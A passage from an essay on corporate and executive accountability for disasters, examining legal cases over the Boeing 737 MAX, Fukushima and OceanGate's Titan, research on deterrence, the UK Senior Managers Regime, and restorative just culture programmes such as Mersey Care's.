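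An early case under the Act shows that a company can be convicted when its directors are not. In May 2008 Steven Berry went onto the roof of a factory in Hyde, near Manchester, to mend a leak and fell about 13 metres through a skylight. *Regina v Lion Steel Equipment Limited* (Gilbart, 2012) records that the company pleaded guilty to corporate manslaughter. The judge fined it £480,000. Prosecutors had also charged three directors with manslaughter but obtained no convictions against them.

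Causation is a further obstacle, especially for decisions about budgets and maintenance. Four people died in an explosion at a wood mill in Cheshire in 2015. The appeal judges accepted, in a judgment published by The National Archives, that there was evidence that negligence by the company, Wood Treatment Limited, and a Mr Boden had made an explosion much more likely. The corporate manslaughter charge still failed because the explosion might well have happened anyway. According to Pinsent Masons' *Acquittals highlight high bar to UK corporate manslaughter prosecution*, prosecutors had to exclude any realistic possibility of an innocent cause.

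The imaginary chief executive who cut maintenance at 40 fuel depots could use the same argument, since about a quarter of the later fires would have happened anyway. Unless something in the wreckage connected a particular fire to the cut, a jury could hardly be sure that the cut had caused it. Leadership decisions often make an existing danger worse in this way. British health and safety law partly avoids this problem, because it makes exposing people to a risk an offence even if nobody can prove what caused the deaths.

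### The decisions behind the 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered flight control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had not mentioned MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives published its investigation in September 2020. It traced the crashes to poor technical assumptions, pressure to compete with Airbus, concealment by Boeing and weak supervision by the FAA, and it documented many of the decisions involved:

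- Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without training in a simulator, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if they needed it.
- In 2013, employees discussed presenting MCAS as an extension of an existing system, which would avoid extra certification work and training.
- A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result catastrophic, but the company went on assuming that pilots would respond within about four seconds.
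- In 2018, a factory manager asked the head of the 737 programme to stop production because exhausted workers were making mistakes, and production continued.

The chief project engineer, who had approved the design of MCAS, told the committee he had not known that it relied on a single sensor or that the test pilot had struggled. Diane Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy fits his account well. But Boeing's leaders had set the goal of avoiding simulator training, which gave their staff a reason to play down MCAS.

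Members of Congress also questioned Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in front of the victims' families in October 2019. The board removed him that December, and he left with about $62 million in pay and benefits. In 2022 he agreed to pay $1 million to settle a regulator's charges that he had misled investors about the aircraft's safety, without admitting or denying them. The systemic investigation helped accountability here by giving the public a record of decisions made far above the pilots' level.

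### The criminal case against Boeing

Federal prosecutors gave a much narrower account. In January 2021 they charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about MCAS. The same day, they filed an agreement to defer the prosecution. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay a penalty of $243.6 million and more than $2 billion in compensation. The agreement stated that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior management had not facilitated it.

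That statement may be correct about the deception of the FAA, the only crime charged, but that charge provided no way to judge the production schedule, the promise to Southwest or the decision to rely on one sensor. Critics of systemic analysis worry that executives will avoid responsibility by blaming "the system", but Boeing's executives were helped more by an explanation that blamed two employees.

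Prosecutors charged one of the two, Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot for the MAX. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him how far they had expanded MCAS. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours. Jurors do not give reasons, so nobody can say how much weight they gave the company's wider failings. Prosecutors charged nobody else over the crashes.

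The case against the company lasted much longer. The US Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* gives the main dates. In May 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but in December 2024 the judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the plea deal, partly because of how an independent monitor would be chosen. The agreement that replaced it in May 2025 was worth $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the victims' families, and had neither a guilty plea nor an independent monitor.

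O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the Justice Department had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing and so spare it any further punishment. That fear was reasonable after Forkner's acquittal, but the dismissal meant that no court would hear the evidence against the company.

Some of the families appealed. The Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had consulted the families properly about the 2025 agreement, and that the court had no jurisdiction to review whether dropping the charge was in the public interest. O'Connor had ruled in 2023 that prosecutors broke the law by not consulting the families before the 2021 agreement, but the appeal judges said it was now too late to challenge that agreement because Boeing's breach had ended it. The families' lawyer complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore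 Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, that the same court had turned them away in 2023 for coming too early.

The Fifth Circuit refused in May 2026 to rehear Boeing's criminal case, which the Justice Department had dropped (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Prosecutors can bring the charge back if Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement, which runs for two years.

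The families have done better in the civil courts. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose husband Mick died on the Ethiopian flight, heard Boeing accept full responsibility for the crash in a public courtroom for the first time. A jury awarded the family $29 million, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. Because Boeing had accepted liability, the jury only had to decide how much the company should pay, and no executive had to explain a decision.

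### Two suits against Boeing's directors

Shareholders can sometimes sue directors on the company's behalf, and any money they win goes to the company. Boeing is incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a duty of oversight, usually called the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting serious legal and safety risks to them, and must not knowingly ignore the reports they receive.

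Boeing's shareholders brought such a suit after the MAX crashes, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed most of it to proceed. She found they had adequately alleged that the board had no means of overseeing safety before the Lion Air crash and that it ignored warning signs between the two crashes (The D&O Diary, 2021). She dismissed the claims against the company's officers (Potter Anderson, *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety and to separate the jobs of chief executive and chair.

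The shareholders could bring this case without showing that a director had known about MCAS, because a systemic failing, the lack of any safety reporting to the board, was itself a breach. In the P&O case, the company's lack of a reliable system had not helped prosecutors, because the identification doctrine required a guilty individual.

The second suit followed an accident on 5 January 2024, when a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. Boeing factory workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and had not reinstalled the bolts. They did not record the removal, and nobody inspected the work. The NTSB linked the accident to "systemic nonconformance issues" at Boeing. In August 2026 the same judge dismissed the shareholders' claims in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026). Her ruling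 shows how hard it is to turn a systemic finding into a case against directors.

The shareholders had to show that directors acted in bad faith by consciously disregarding their duties. Even gross negligence is not enough. The shareholders listed 95 pages of reports to the board about inexperienced workers, defective parts, missing tools and poor records, and argued that nearly all of them were warnings. Zurn replied that these reports showed the oversight system working. The new safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years, and managers had usually told it what they were doing about each problem.

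She also required a close connection between the warnings and the accident, so "general risks" did not count as red flags. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on a systemic explanation, because the more widely Boeing's problems were spread, the harder it was to call any one of them a warning to the directors about missing bolts.

Delaware courts defer to directors far more on business risks than on compliance with the law. Zurn treated Boeing's production targets as a business decision, noted that the company had sometimes delayed production increases, and found nothing to suggest that directors knew the targets were unsafe or illegal. The claim that executives should repay bonuses linked to those targets also failed. The leadership decisions that systemic analysts find most often concern targets and budgets, so this deference protects directors where their influence on safety may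 be greatest.

Zurn had good reason to be cautious. If shareholders could use every report to the board as evidence of bad faith, directors would be safer asking for fewer reports. But some of the warnings seem stronger than she allowed. Managers told the board in 2023 that workers were still wrongly certifying steps as complete about as often as in 2021, and that efforts to fix this had "not yet" produced meaningful improvement. The board also heard that the FAA had taken formal actions against Boeing. Some of those actions concerned the records that workers must keep when they remove parts, but the shareholders could not show that directors knew this. Delaware courts consider whether directors consciously looked away, not whether they should have found out, as Dennis Thompson's standard would require.

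In dismissing the suit, Zurn had to decide only whether most of the directors faced so serious a risk of liability that they could not fairly consider suing on Boeing's behalf, not whether they had done their job well. The reporting system that Boeing built because of the first suit helped defeat the second. Lawyers at Fried Frank think her ruling may make oversight claims harder to bring (Yim, Cohen and Weiden, *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*). Other claims, that shareholders were misled about safety, survived early challenges in federal court.

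### The executives of the Fukushima plant

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and cut power to its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. In 2012 a commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made. It blamed the operator, TEPCO, as well as the regulators and the government, but attributed the root causes to the organizational and regulatory system rather than to the competence of any individual.

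The commission and other investigators also established what TEPCO had known. In 2002 a government research body had warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, which runs past Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used that assessment to estimate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, where the main buildings stood 10 metres above the sea. That July, Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive, decided to ask a society of civil engineers to study the method before TEPCO built any defences. The study was unfinished when the tsunami came.

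Prosecutors twice declined to charge anyone. A citizens' panel, which can overrule prosecutors under Japanese law, insisted on a trial. Court-appointed lawyers then prosecuted Muto, his colleague Ichiro Takekuro and the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, for negligence causing death and injury. The victims included 44 patients who died after staff and rescuers evacuated them from a hospital and a care home. Shareholders separately sued TEPCO's former leaders on the company's behalf.

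| Court and year | Did the 2002 assessment make the danger foreseeable enough to require action? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo District Court, criminal case, 2019 | No, not enough to require TEPCO to shut the plant | Acquitted all three men |
| Tokyo District Court, shareholders' suit, 2022 | Yes, and TEPCO could have made key buildings watertight | Ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about ¥13.3 trillion |
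| Supreme Court, criminal case, 2025 | No | Upheld the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro; Katsumata had died |
| Tokyo High Court, shareholders' suit, 2025 | No, not enough to require TEPCO to shut the plant | Cancelled the order to pay |

Much of the disagreement between the two civil courts was about what the executives should have done. A warning too uncertain to justify closing a power station can still justify installing watertight doors. Criminal courts require stronger proof than civil ones, but that difference cannot explain a disagreement between two civil courts.

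A rough calculation shows the difference between flood-proofing the plant and closing it. The 2002 assessment put the chance of such an earthquake in any one stretch of the trench at about 6% over 30 years, or 0.2% a year. If an executive thought the assessment had only an even chance of being right, and that only half of such earthquakes would flood the plant, the yearly chance of a flood would be 0.2% × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.05%. Multiplying that by the ¥13.3 trillion loss gives an average loss of about ¥6.7 billion a year. On those figures, watertight doors and rooms costing ¥20 billion would have paid for themselves in about three years. Closing the plant would have cost far more than ¥6.7 billion a year in replacement fuel alone.

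The 2022 judgment therefore seems closer to the right question, because it considered a cheaper precaution as well as the most drastic one. Hindsight weakens it, though, because judges who know where the water came in can easily pick the doors that needed sealing, while TEPCO's engineers in 2008 were mostly planning a sea wall. The shareholders said they would appeal the 2025 reversal to the Supreme Court.

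The systemic findings mostly helped the people seeking accountability, even though the results have gone against them. Investigators found the 15.7-metre estimate and Muto's response to it, which gave the citizens' panel and the shareholders a specific decision to challenge. The criminal trial then produced testimony and internal documents that the shareholders could use. The commission's remark about individual competence helped the defence in public debate, but the courts relied on foreseeability, which they would have had to decide whatever the commission had written.

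Courts continue to order TEPCO itself to pay compensation. Xinhua's *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (张, 2026) reported that on 2 September 2026 a court in Osaka ordered the company to compensate some of 221 evacuees. The group had asked for ¥2.9 billion from TEPCO and the government and won about ¥90 million, all from TEPCO. Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reported another award against the company in October. Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for an accident whether or not it was at fault, so evacuees can win compensation without proving that any executive should have foreseen the tsunami.

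The government has avoided liability on different grounds. The Osaka court followed a 2022 Supreme Court decision and held that the accident would have been hard to prevent even if officials had regulated TEPCO properly. Officials who failed to act on a warning have a defence much like Wood Treatment's, that the disaster might have happened anyway.

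## Whether personal penalties for executives make organizations safer

Courts rarely penalize executives personally for accidents, as the Boeing and Fukushima cases showed, and many people think this makes accidents more likely. They argue that executives weigh what they could gain and lose, so an executive who could lose her savings, job or freedom will take fewer risks with other people's lives.

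The argument works only if the threat outweighs what the executive stands to gain. The imaginary chief executive's maintenance cut added 3 percentage points to the yearly chance of a major fire at her fuel depots. If the cut earns her a £100,000 bonus, and a fire would bring a one-in-five chance of a £1 million personal fine, the cut adds £6,000 a year to her expected fines (0.03 × 0.2 × £1 million). If she thinks her engineer exaggerated the danger tenfold, she would put the figure at £600.

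Now suppose the law fined her for making the cut without properly answering the engineer's warning, whether or not a fire followed, and inspectors caught one such decision in five. Her expected fine would be 0.2 × £1 million = £200,000, however safe she thought the depots were. On these figures, the same fine deters her only if it applies to a decision inspectors can check, because a disaster is too rare.

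### Evidence from research on corporate crime

In her 1998 article, Vaughan reviewed research on whether managers calculate in this way. Some clearly did. Executives who fixed prices in the American electrical equipment industry said they had known it was illegal. A Ford memo compared the cost of making the Pinto safer with the cost of the expected deaths, at $200,000 a life.

Most of the evidence was against the idea that personal penalties deter misconduct. Grabosky examined 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies and found signs in only 2 that anyone had carefully weighed the advantages and disadvantages. Another study followed white-collar offenders for 126 months and found no sign that prison had deterred them from offending again. Surveys that asked managers about imaginary offences found some deterrent effect in some situations. Vaughan distrusted these surveys because respondents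 learned from them that the conduct was illegal and what consequences they might face, which managers at work often don't know.

Neither of the first two studies settles whether personal penalties make organizations safer. Grabosky studied only cases where misconduct had happened, which left out anyone the law had deterred. The prison study looked at people the courts had already punished, so it cannot show whether their punishment deterred others.

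Newer reviews combine many more studies. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) sorted the evidence into 40 categories by type of measure, study design and whether the study looked at individuals, companies or places, but could calculate an average effect for only 19 of them. Most of the averages pointed towards less offending but were not statistically significant, and some measures appeared to make offending worse. Punitive sanctions, such as fines and prosecution, had few significant effects. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, had a consistent effect on individuals but not on companies. Weaker study designs tended to show more deterrence, which is a reason to discount some of the favourable results.

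Two years later, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) analysed 80 effects from 58 studies. Among single measures, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and that result varied with the type of study. Combinations of measures consistently deterred both individuals and companies. The two analyses come from largely the same researchers but differ on whether regulatory policy affects companies, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on either. *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018) warned that averaging results is problematic when a field defines its subject as loosely as this one does. "Corporate crime" can mean price-fixing, exposing workers to toxic substances or failing to file a report.

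Supporters of tougher penalties can fairly reply that nobody has properly tested such penalties. Simpson and colleagues note that corporate offenders face a low risk of detection, and that fines are often smaller than the harm. The weak results may therefore reflect poor enforcement. A more basic limitation is that this research measures law-breaking. Many decisions that led to accidents, such as BP's 25% cost target, broke no law, so the studies provide little evidence on whether a new penalty would have changed them.

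### When risky conduct seems normal

Vaughan explains the weak results by arguing that people who have come to see a practice as normal expect it to bring benefits, so they do not consider the threat of punishment. She developed this idea from the Challenger launch but also applied it to deliberate crimes. The price-fixers knew they were breaking the law, but they were following industry customs and did not think they were doing wrong.

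A penalty can deter someone who sees nothing wrong with an act, provided that she knows it is forbidden and expects to be caught. Many drivers think speeding is normal, for example, but still slow down for a camera. A penalty cannot deter someone who doesn't realize that she is taking a risk or breaking a rule. The engineers and managers who gradually came to accept more O-ring damage on the shuttle didn't realize this, since they were following NASA's procedures.

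Her warning that a dismissed manager's successor will face the same pressures is harder to answer. Personal penalties, unlike corporate fines, at least take no money from the organization, and a successor who has seen the previous manager punished might refuse the job without a bigger budget. But that would help only if the organization couldn't find a less cautious candidate willing to take the job on the existing budget.

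### OceanGate's chief executive

On 18 June 2023 the submersible *Titan* imploded on its way to the wreck of the *Titanic*, killing all five people aboard. The pilot was Stockton Rush, chief executive of OceanGate, the company that ran the dives. In the Surfing Complexity blog post *The problems that accountability can't fix*, Lorin Hochstein argues that Rush was "maximally accountable", because a mistake would kill him. He dived anyway because he had misjudged the danger. Rush gave the last dive a risk score of 35, when the average for earlier dives was 36. Hochstein concludes that holding executives accountable won't prevent disasters if they misjudge the risk. In the fuel depot calculation, a bigger penalty does little if the executive multiplies it by a probability close to zero.

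The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) supports part of this. The investigators attribute Rush's decision to keep diving after signs of hull damage partly to overconfidence. But the risk score is poor evidence of what he believed, because the investigators found no record of how OceanGate calculated it and no dive that the company had cancelled over the problems the score was meant to count.

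Rush also held to his mistaken idea of the risk despite many attempts to correct it. In January 2018 his director of marine operations listed safety problems and argued for more hull tests. Rush fired him within days. The director complained to the US workplace safety regulator, OceanGate sued him, and he withdrew the complaint that December. The regulator, which had a backlog, had never begun to investigate. More than 20 submersible specialists signed a letter of concern, and Rush telephoned one of them to say he was displeased.

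That first hull cracked in 2019, and OceanGate built another. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang inside *Titan* as it neared the surface. Sensors then recorded a change in how the hull behaved under pressure. Rush had often said that his monitoring system would give ample warning if the hull became noisy after a quiet period, and in 2022 the hull did. According to the Coast Guard, seeing the trend in the dive log did not take much engineering expertise. Under Dennis Thompson's criteria, this kind of ignorance would not excuse Rush, because he had the information and had driven away people who could have explained it.

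Rush also needed the dives to continue. OceanGate asked employees to go without pay for a time in 2023, and Rush lent the company his own money. The company left *Titan* outdoors for most of a Canadian winter to save money. Rush's fear of dying gave him a reason to be careful, but he also had a reason to dive because his company's survival depended on it. Hochstein calls this sort of conflict a double bind.

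Hochstein uses "accountable" to mean having something to lose. Rush was hardly accountable at all by Mark Bovens's definition, since no forum effectively questioned him or imposed consequences. He controlled what the board heard, and a retired admiral on the board could not recall any member objecting to a plan. After the first hull cracked, Rush reportedly told the engineering director that two board members wanted someone to take responsibility, and that it would not be Rush. The engineering director, who had warned him about the hull, lost his job. OceanGate is therefore evidence that an executive's own exposure to danger is a poor substitute for oversight, but not that oversight would have failed.

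In spring 2019 the same engineer refused to approve that year's *Titanic* expedition. His refusal forced Rush to schedule more test dives, and before one of these a pilot found the crack. Hochstein favours a similar remedy, in which someone outside the double bind has the authority to say that a plan is unsafe. But the engineer depended on Rush for his job, and by the 2023 expedition nobody held his post.

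Rush trusted the hull, so penalties for an implosion were unlikely to influence him, but penalties for diving in an uncertified vessel might have. He knew that no authority had certified *Titan*, because the waiver his passengers signed said so. The Coast Guard found that he had obtained a captain's licence by overstating the vessel's tonnage, and that OceanGate called its paying passengers "mission specialists" to conceal that they were passengers. He presumably cared what regulators might do if he went to this trouble to avoid them. The investigators thought that early government intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or give up its *Titanic* plans. That is a guess, and an employee recalled Rush saying he could "buy a congressman" if the Coast Guard became a problem. Still, an order to stop diving would have applied even though he trusted the hull.

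### Named duties for senior bankers

The best-known attempt to make executives personally answerable before anything goes wrong is in British banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or "hiding behind collective decision-making". In response, Britain set up the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016. A regulator must approve each senior manager as fit for the post, and each manager has a written statement of duties. Firms must also give certain responsibilities, such as whistleblowing and outsourcing, to a named person. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to carry out their duties, so a regulator can ask what a manager did about a problem without having to prove that she caused a particular loss.

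The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reported that around 95% of the firms it surveyed, and 94% of the senior managers, saw positive effects on behaviour. The authority supervises banks and insurers, so it was asking people it regulates about its own rules, and they had some reason to answer favourably. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objected that the survey covered less than 10% of the firms concerned. The authority also could not tell whether the regime had led to larger or more frequent cuts in executives' pay.

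Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* reports that an industry survey of 60 senior managers at 25 institutions found banks had become more cautious about risk. There was less evidence of change among other staff. In interviews published by the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2024), some people described more conscientious decisions and clearer records, while others said that managers "lawyer up" or avoid risk to protect themselves. Both could be true of the same bank. A manager who writes down why she rejected a warning may be thinking harder about it or preparing her defence, and a regulator can use the record in either case.

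None of these studies measured whether banks became safer. Researchers could partly test this by comparing banks with investment and advice firms, most of which joined the regime only in December 2019. If misconduct fell faster at banks between 2016 and 2019, that would be some evidence that the regime helped, although regulators were also changing other rules for banks.

If behaviour did improve, fear of penalties may not be the main reason. The journalist Huw Jones reported that lawyers were surprised by how few sanctions regulators had imposed. One was a 2018 fine for Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, for trying to identify a whistleblower. Telling a manager that she is responsible for a problem may change what she does even if she never expects a fine. Assigning responsibility also reduces the problem of many hands, because the firm has to decide in advance who will answer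 for what. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) set out to reduce the burden on firms while keeping the regime's overall effect on standards.

OceanGate shows why making a named person responsible for safety needs the backing of an outside authority. The company's safety manual called for a director of safety, but investigators could not find anyone who had held the post, and several employees assumed it was Rush. A regulator with powers like those in British banking could have asked the company to name a director and refused to approve Rush. Without such a regulator, Rush could have appointed someone and ignored them, as he often ignored the mission directors who were supposed to be able to cancel a dive.

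### Other reasons to penalize an executive

Even if penalties deterred nobody, there would be other reasons to impose them. Besides public accountability, Vaughan mentions restitution and retribution.

Some people hold that a person who recklessly endangers others deserves punishment, whatever its effect on anyone else. The same view rules out making an example of a manager who did nothing wrong. The Coast Guard concluded that Rush's negligence had contributed to the deaths of the other four people. If he had survived, its investigators would have recommended sending his case to the Justice Department, which would have decided whether to pursue a criminal investigation.

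His death made punishment impossible, but an official body still reported publicly what he had done. For some families, that acknowledgement may matter as much as a criminal sentence. It has less legal value, because American law bars such reports as evidence in civil suits.

Removing an executive protects people from her decisions. It can work even when no threat would deter her, and a board can usually do it without proving negligence. Removal would have been the most useful sanction against Rush, who trusted his hull enough to dive in it himself. Vaughan's warning about successors applies less to him than to a NASA manager, because as OceanGate's founder and main investor he had created many of the pressures himself. A new chief executive would still have been short of money, but might have listened to the engineers.

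## Restorative accountability, from staff to executives

Dismissing or fining an executive does not by itself give the people she harmed an explanation, an apology or compensation. Sidney Dekker, who objects to tests that sort conduct by culpability, thinks an organization should start with what those people need. He designed his restorative just culture mainly for front-line staff, but its questions apply just as well to executives.

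### The method step by step

Dekker's *Restorative Just Culture Checklist* contrasts the questions people ask in a retributive process with those they ask in a restorative one. The retributive questions cover which rule someone broke, how serious the breach was and what the consequences should be. The restorative questions are about who is hurt, what they need and whose obligation it is to meet that need.

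The organization begins by listing everyone the incident has hurt. Besides patients or passengers, the list usually includes the staff involved, whom safety researchers call "second victims", and may include colleagues, families and the local community. These people then discuss what each of them needs and agree on who can meet each need. *Healing after harm* (Wailling, Wilkinson and Marshall, 2020) describes a voluntary meeting run by trained facilitators. People often sit in a circle and pass around an object that gives its holder the right to speak. They say what happened and how it affected them, then decide together how to repair the harm and prevent more.

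After the fire at the imaginary fuel company, whose chief executive had cut maintenance against her engineer's advice, the answers might look like this:

| Who is hurt | What they may need | Who must meet the need |
|---|---|---|
| Families of the three people killed | An explanation, an apology, compensation | The technician, for the alarm test he did not do; the chief executive, for the budget cut; the company, for the money |
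| The technician | Psychological support and a workload he can manage | His manager and the chief executive |
| Staff and neighbours at the other depots | The truth about overdue alarm tests, and working alarms | The chief engineer and the board |

A retributive process would probably stop at the technician, because he broke a rule and the chief executive did not. The restorative questions lead to her because only she can explain why she rejected the engineer's memo. But they may not reach her if the organizers decide that the families need to know only why the alarm failed, because the technician's account may then seem to be enough.

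Dekker describes an account as something people tell and learn from, rather than a debt they settle. As Mark Bovens defines it, accountability also requires that a forum can judge the account and that whoever gives it may face consequences.

### Mersey Care

Mersey Care, an NHS trust in the Liverpool area, provides mental health and community care and employs about 8,000 people. In 2014 it had an unusually high number of disciplinary cases. Managers tried to process them better and faster, but this didn't reduce the number. In *Transforming organisational culture principles and practice of restorative just culture*, the trust's chief executive, Rafferty, and workforce director, Oates, recall asking senior clinicians what stopped them from being open. Half mentioned fear, blame, dismissal or something similar.

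Starting in 2015, the trust changed its approach over 18 months. Managers stopped suspending staff without evidence of a threat, and replaced investigations of supposed offenders with conversations among everyone involved. They removed judgmental language from policies, offered more counselling and held reviews within 72 hours of an incident instead of five working days. Staff volunteered as "ambassadors" for the new approach. Oates says some employees asked whether everything was now allowed, but that the trust still drew clear lines of accountability.

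Kaur, de Boer and colleagues (2019), in *Restorative Just Culture*, found that disciplinary cases and suspensions in two of the trust's units fell from 66 before the change to 37 after it. Reports of adverse events rose by 7% to 18% a year from 2014 to 2017, and yearly requests for counselling rose from an average of 283 to 378. The researchers also estimated that the programme saved the trust about £2.5 million a year.

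The fall in disciplinary cases shows that managers kept their promise to suspend fewer people, but it does not show that patients were safer. The rise in reporting is more encouraging, but Kaur and colleagues had to assume that the number of incidents had stayed about the same, and part of the rise may have come before the programme began.

The estimate of savings is much weaker. Kaur and colleagues found about £4 million a year in lower salary costs and £1 million in lower legal and termination costs, then assumed, without giving evidence, that the programme had caused half of the total. Corrected for inflation and for the organizations the trust had taken over, the salary bill was £157 million in each of the two years before the change, £143 million in the next year and £154 million in the year after. Most of the saving therefore came from a single year. The correction for takeovers removed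 £44 million from the last year's figure, so a small error in it could outweigh the whole estimated saving. The savings they could trace to less sick leave and fewer paid suspensions were only about £160,000.

The design of the study also favoured a good result. The researchers interviewed mostly executives and managers, not front-line staff, and had no similar trust for comparison. The five authors included Rafferty and Oates, as well as Dekker, whose work had inspired the programme. The paper says the researchers had no part in running the programme. But NHS England's *Just and learning culture central to improving care*, written while the study was under way, described the study as "highlighting the economic case" for just culture. It also acknowledged that some parts of the trust had embraced just culture more than others.

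Other health services have reported similar changes. *The last resort* describes a Welsh health board that told managers to use formal discipline only when other options would not work, and its results resembled Mersey Care's. This suggests that much of the fall in cases at Mersey Care may have come from a decision to discipline fewer people, which does not require restorative meetings. In *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, Turner and colleagues examined 19 incident reviews under a restorative framework that included patients and families. The average number of recommendations rose from 1.9 to 3.9 per incident, though more recommendations are not necessarily better ones. Clinicians told patients or families what had happened in 15 of the 19 cases.

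### Why some programmes failed

Restorative programmes seem harder to sustain when managers have to explain their decisions. *Scoping Review of Restorative Justice in Academics and Medicine* describes a company whose management introduced a just culture, saw good results and then stopped it. The managers were used to making decisions in private and thought openness had become too risky.

Boskeljon-Horst, Steinmetz and Dekker (2024), in *Restorative Just Culture*, compared seven cases to find out what helps or hinders a restorative response. They concluded that leaders often feel pressure to look decisive, especially when politicians or journalists are watching, and that punishing someone looks more decisive than holding a meeting. Leaders also fear that full disclosure will reveal their own part in the incident. In an earlier study of the Royal Netherlands Air Force, *Learning from the complexities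 of fostering a restorative just culture in practice*, Boskeljon-Horst, Snoek and van Baarle noted that a competitive, hierarchical culture can make openness difficult.

In one of the seven cases, a worker who prepared dangerous goods for air transport told his supervisor six times that a load was badly packed and labelled. The supervisor had it sent anyway. Inspectors happened to check it on arrival, and the authorities fined the worker 15 times, up to €1,500 each time. They later withdrew the fines, but nobody had let him give his side of the story, and he burned out and left the profession. Asking who was obliged to put things right would have identified the supervisor.

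Some of the other cases went well. A military pilot who had lost his colleagues' trust apologized to them and regained it. The parents of a baby who died after surgery were threatening to sue a hospital until a retired surgeon with no connection to it answered their questions. Neither case required a senior manager to explain their own decision to the people it had harmed. Five of the seven cases came from the Dutch armed forces, and two of the authors had observed or facilitated them, so the findings may not apply everywhere. But the fear of exposing management is probably common in large organizations, and it is a serious obstacle to using the method with executives.

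### What an executive would have to do

The fuel company's chief executive would first have to meet the bereaved families, if they wanted to meet her. A retired surgeon could satisfy the baby's parents because their questions were medical, but the families of the fire victims would want to know why someone had made the cut after two warnings. No outside expert or company lawyer could answer that for her.

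She would also have to tell the families what she decided and why, and give them the engineer's memo, the auditor's warning and any reply she made. Saying only that the company had "faced cost pressures" would not be enough. Her lawyers would probably tell her to say nothing, since the families or a prosecutor could use her words against her.

A European airline in Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues' study solved this problem for its pilots. Crews can review a replay of an unusual flight with the airline, which agrees beforehand not to start a disciplinary process or safety investigation. The airline gets information it could hardly obtain any other way. A chief executive has a weaker claim to such a promise. One compromise would protect what she says at the meeting but still let prosecutors use the budget and the memo.

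To repair the harm, the company would have to compensate the families, test the overdue alarms and restore enough of the maintenance budget to keep the alarms working. If shareholders or insurers pay for everything, as insurers did when Boeing's directors settled over the 737 MAX, the executive pays nothing. She could at least give up the bonus she earned from cutting that budget, though this would cover only a small part of the bill.

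It is harder to decide whether the chief executive should stay. Dekker wants organizations to help staff return to work after an incident, and his checklist includes the question, "If you fire someone, what have you fixed?" Sacking the technician would fix very little, since his replacement would have the same impossible workload. The chief executive set that workload, so removing her might fix a good deal, unless the board had forced the cut on her. But she also knows more than anyone about how the decision was made. The board could keep her for a fixed period and require her to report to the families on the repairs, provided someone else controlled the maintenance budget.

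Resigning can also be a way to avoid explaining anything. The criminologist John Braithwaite and the lawyer Brent Fisse interviewed staff at the head offices of Japanese companies and found several customs for deciding who answers for wrongdoing, including "captain of the ship" responsibility, which falls on the person in command. They warned that such customs can be unjust and ineffective when a group made the decision. A chief executive who resigns the day after a fire may satisfy the public while the directors who approved her budget stay on and nobody asks them about it. She should give her account before she leaves.

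### The surgical mesh process in New Zealand

New Zealand has tried the restorative method nationally in response to harm from surgical mesh, a net-like implant that supports weakened tissue, such as in hernia and pelvic repairs. Some patients suffered chronic pain, infection and erosion of the mesh, and the NZ Herald reported that some had attempted suicide. In 2019 the Ministry of Health designed a process with restorative justice researchers and the patient group Mesh Down Under.

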